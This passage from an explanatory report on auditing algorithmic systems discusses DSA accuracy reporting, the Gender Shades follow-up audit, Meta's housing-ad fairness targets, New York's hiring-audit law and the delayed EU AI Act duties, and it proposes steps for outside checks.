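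TikTok reversed more removals than its stated precision implied were wrongful, which raises a question about this kind of measurement. But TikTok reported that precision as a measurement and didn't promise to meet it, so the gap wouldn't show that TikTok had missed a target even if both figures covered exactly the same decisions.

### What a checkable report contains

The DSA requires platforms to report precision and recall and to explain how they calculated them. Agarwal and colleagues found nothing in the Act or its reporting template that requires a target in advance. They propose that a checkable report should contain at least:

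- the exact group of decisions, or *slice*, including the policy, market, language, product, enforcement system and dates
- the number of decisions in the slice, and how many of them users could appeal
- the reversals of those same decisions, and the confirmed misses
- the target, when the platform set it, what it applies to, and a statement that it doesn't depend on complaint outcomes
- the source of each accuracy figure, whether a sample, complaints or mere assertion
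- the assumed share of mistaken reversals and mistaken reports, and how large that share would have to be to overturn a finding
- the rule for deciding when a slice has too few possible appeals to be informative
- the result, which is either a contradiction, no contradiction or uninformative.

They think most of the counts are already available, or nearly so, under the EU template. The target is the main addition.

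A company that faces punishment for missing a target has an incentive to choose an easy one. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* suggests requiring companies to publish the same target they use internally and to give a reason for each change. That would help only if a regulator could inspect internal planning documents, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the two targets match. A company could also keep its target but move difficult cases out of the slice being measured, so the definition of the slice has to stay fixed.

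### Do outside audits change what companies fix?

The best-known evidence comes from facial analysis. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades reported that commercial systems that classify faces as male or female were wrong much more often about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. It named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit hadn't named.

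| | Named in the audit? | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | about 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | about 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | about 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points | 8.7% |

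The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. All three released new versions within about seven months of the audit. Kairos and Amazon are a weak comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they might also have improved. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, which is stronger evidence of its influence.

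These companies could fix the errors without accepting more errors of another kind. Their products became more accurate overall, which customers wanted anyway, and being named gave each company a reason to keep up with the others. Auditing faces a harder test when fixing the errors would cost a platform revenue. The improvement was also narrow. A later US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

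Later research generally agrees that publicity helps. The review *AI auditing* (2024) found that academic audits tend to bring the most visible changes when they publicly name a company and attract attention from the press, activists or regulators. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found that large targeted audits helped persuade organisations to abandon algorithms. It studied only abandoned algorithms, so it can't show how often audits achieve nothing. Access to data also matters. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gave outside auditors its data and documentation. The auditors found that DUO's algorithm had discriminated, and the people affected obtained redress.

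Other results are discouraging. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. A 2019 study by Ames and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. This is only indirect evidence about outside audits of AI, because the review was internal and people made the decisions. But random selection makes it a fairer test than a collection of well-known successes.

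New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't tell whether the count is low because few used covered tools or because many didn't comply. The law also doesn't require employers to correct the disparities an audit finds.

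### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

Meta accepted numerical targets in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, which had accused it of showing housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. The targets limit how far the racial and gender makeup of the people who see an ad can differ from that of the people eligible to see it. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but 60% of an ad's views go to women, the difference is 10 points. Meta must keep the difference within 10 points for race on 81% of ads with at least 1,000 views, and for gender on 91.7% of them.

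*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's correction with 36 pairs of purchased ads. The ads in each pair were identical, except that the researchers labelled one as a housing ad, which switched the correction on. The ads were for other things, such as golf and hair products, because Meta forbids running housing ads without the label. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the difference was above 10 points without the correction and below 10 points with it. But the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more.

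Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit ads, where it had no binding target. The researchers ran a hair-product ad that Meta's system tended to show to Black women.

| Label on the ad | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The voluntary version did little, which suggests that the binding target mattered. But this comparison rests on one ad that the researchers ran three times under each label. They also had to estimate the eligible audience from the corrected ads themselves, which may make the correction look more precise than it is. The shares in the table don't depend on that estimate.

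The targets have gaps of their own:

- They count ads, not people. Meta could ignore the largest 19% of ads and still meet the target for race. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta does this, only that the settlement allows it.
- They count views, not viewers. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.
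- They permit Meta to reduce the difference by showing an ad to fewer people in every group.

The last gap can be avoided without giving up fairness. Imana and colleagues tried splitting each ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, at a lower cost.

Meta also proposes and pays the company that verifies its results, though the Justice Department must approve the choice. The reviewer recalculates the differences from figures that Meta supplies. It can't inspect Meta's internal data and doesn't run test ads, so it would catch an arithmetic error but could easily miss a faulty count.

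### How to set up an outside check

1. **Choose the slice.** Start where errors do the most harm or where earlier evidence is worrying, such as hate speech in Slovak or denials of one expensive treatment. Write down which decisions belong to it and don't let the deployer change the definition during the period.

2. **Set targets for both errors.** Base them on the costs to everyone, and add a limit on side effects. In Meta's case, a minimum number of people reached would have prevented it from meeting the target by showing ads to fewer people. Weight results by the number of people affected, or set separate targets for large and small customers.

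3. **Fix the sampling rules externally.** The regulator should choose the sample, its size, the reviewers and the treatment of doubtful cases before seeing results. After Gender Shades, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the faces about which its system was more than 99% confident.

4. **Protect researchers' access.** Researchers who create test accounts or buy test ads risk breaking a company's terms of service. They need legal protection for careful tests and the right to publish without the company's approval. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a route to platforms' data, but Trujillo and colleagues cite work showing substantial barriers in practice.

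5. **Publish by group and language.** An average can meet its target while one group fares badly. Even where the law already requires figures by language, LinkedIn covered 22 of the EU's 24 official languages in its report for late 2025, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

6. **Declare a result and test again.** *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it. After a failure, the regulator should set a deadline and then repeat the test on new cases, because a deployer could otherwise correct only the examples in the original sample.

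### What the law requires so far

The DSA comes closest to this procedure for large online platforms. It requires them to report accuracy figures by language, give researchers access to data, and, under Article 37, undergo an annual independent audit. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must give "a reasonable level of assurance" that the platform complies with the Act, but a platform can comply without committing to any error rate. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) examined audit reports and found inconsistent methods and large differences in technical depth, so two clean reports may not be comparable.

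New York's hiring law requires a yearly audit and a public summary, with penalties starting at $500 (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors must calculate how often a hiring tool selects people from each group but can choose much of the method themselves. Selection rates don't reveal errors. A tool that selects 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women gets a perfect score even if it picks the best-qualified men and chooses the women at random.

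The EU's AI Act will go further for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits but not ordinary content moderation. Under Article 15, providers must state how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in use. Neither article sets a maximum rate for false positives or for misses, though an overseer could treat the stated accuracy as a commitment and test whether the system meets it.

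These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

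Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

The amendments also make testing for bias easier. Checking whether a system makes more errors for one ethnic group requires data on people's ethnicity, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems must detect and correct bias and could already use this data to do so under strict conditions. A new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems but explicitly does not require testing in these cases, so a deployer that would rather not know about its errors can leave the data unused.
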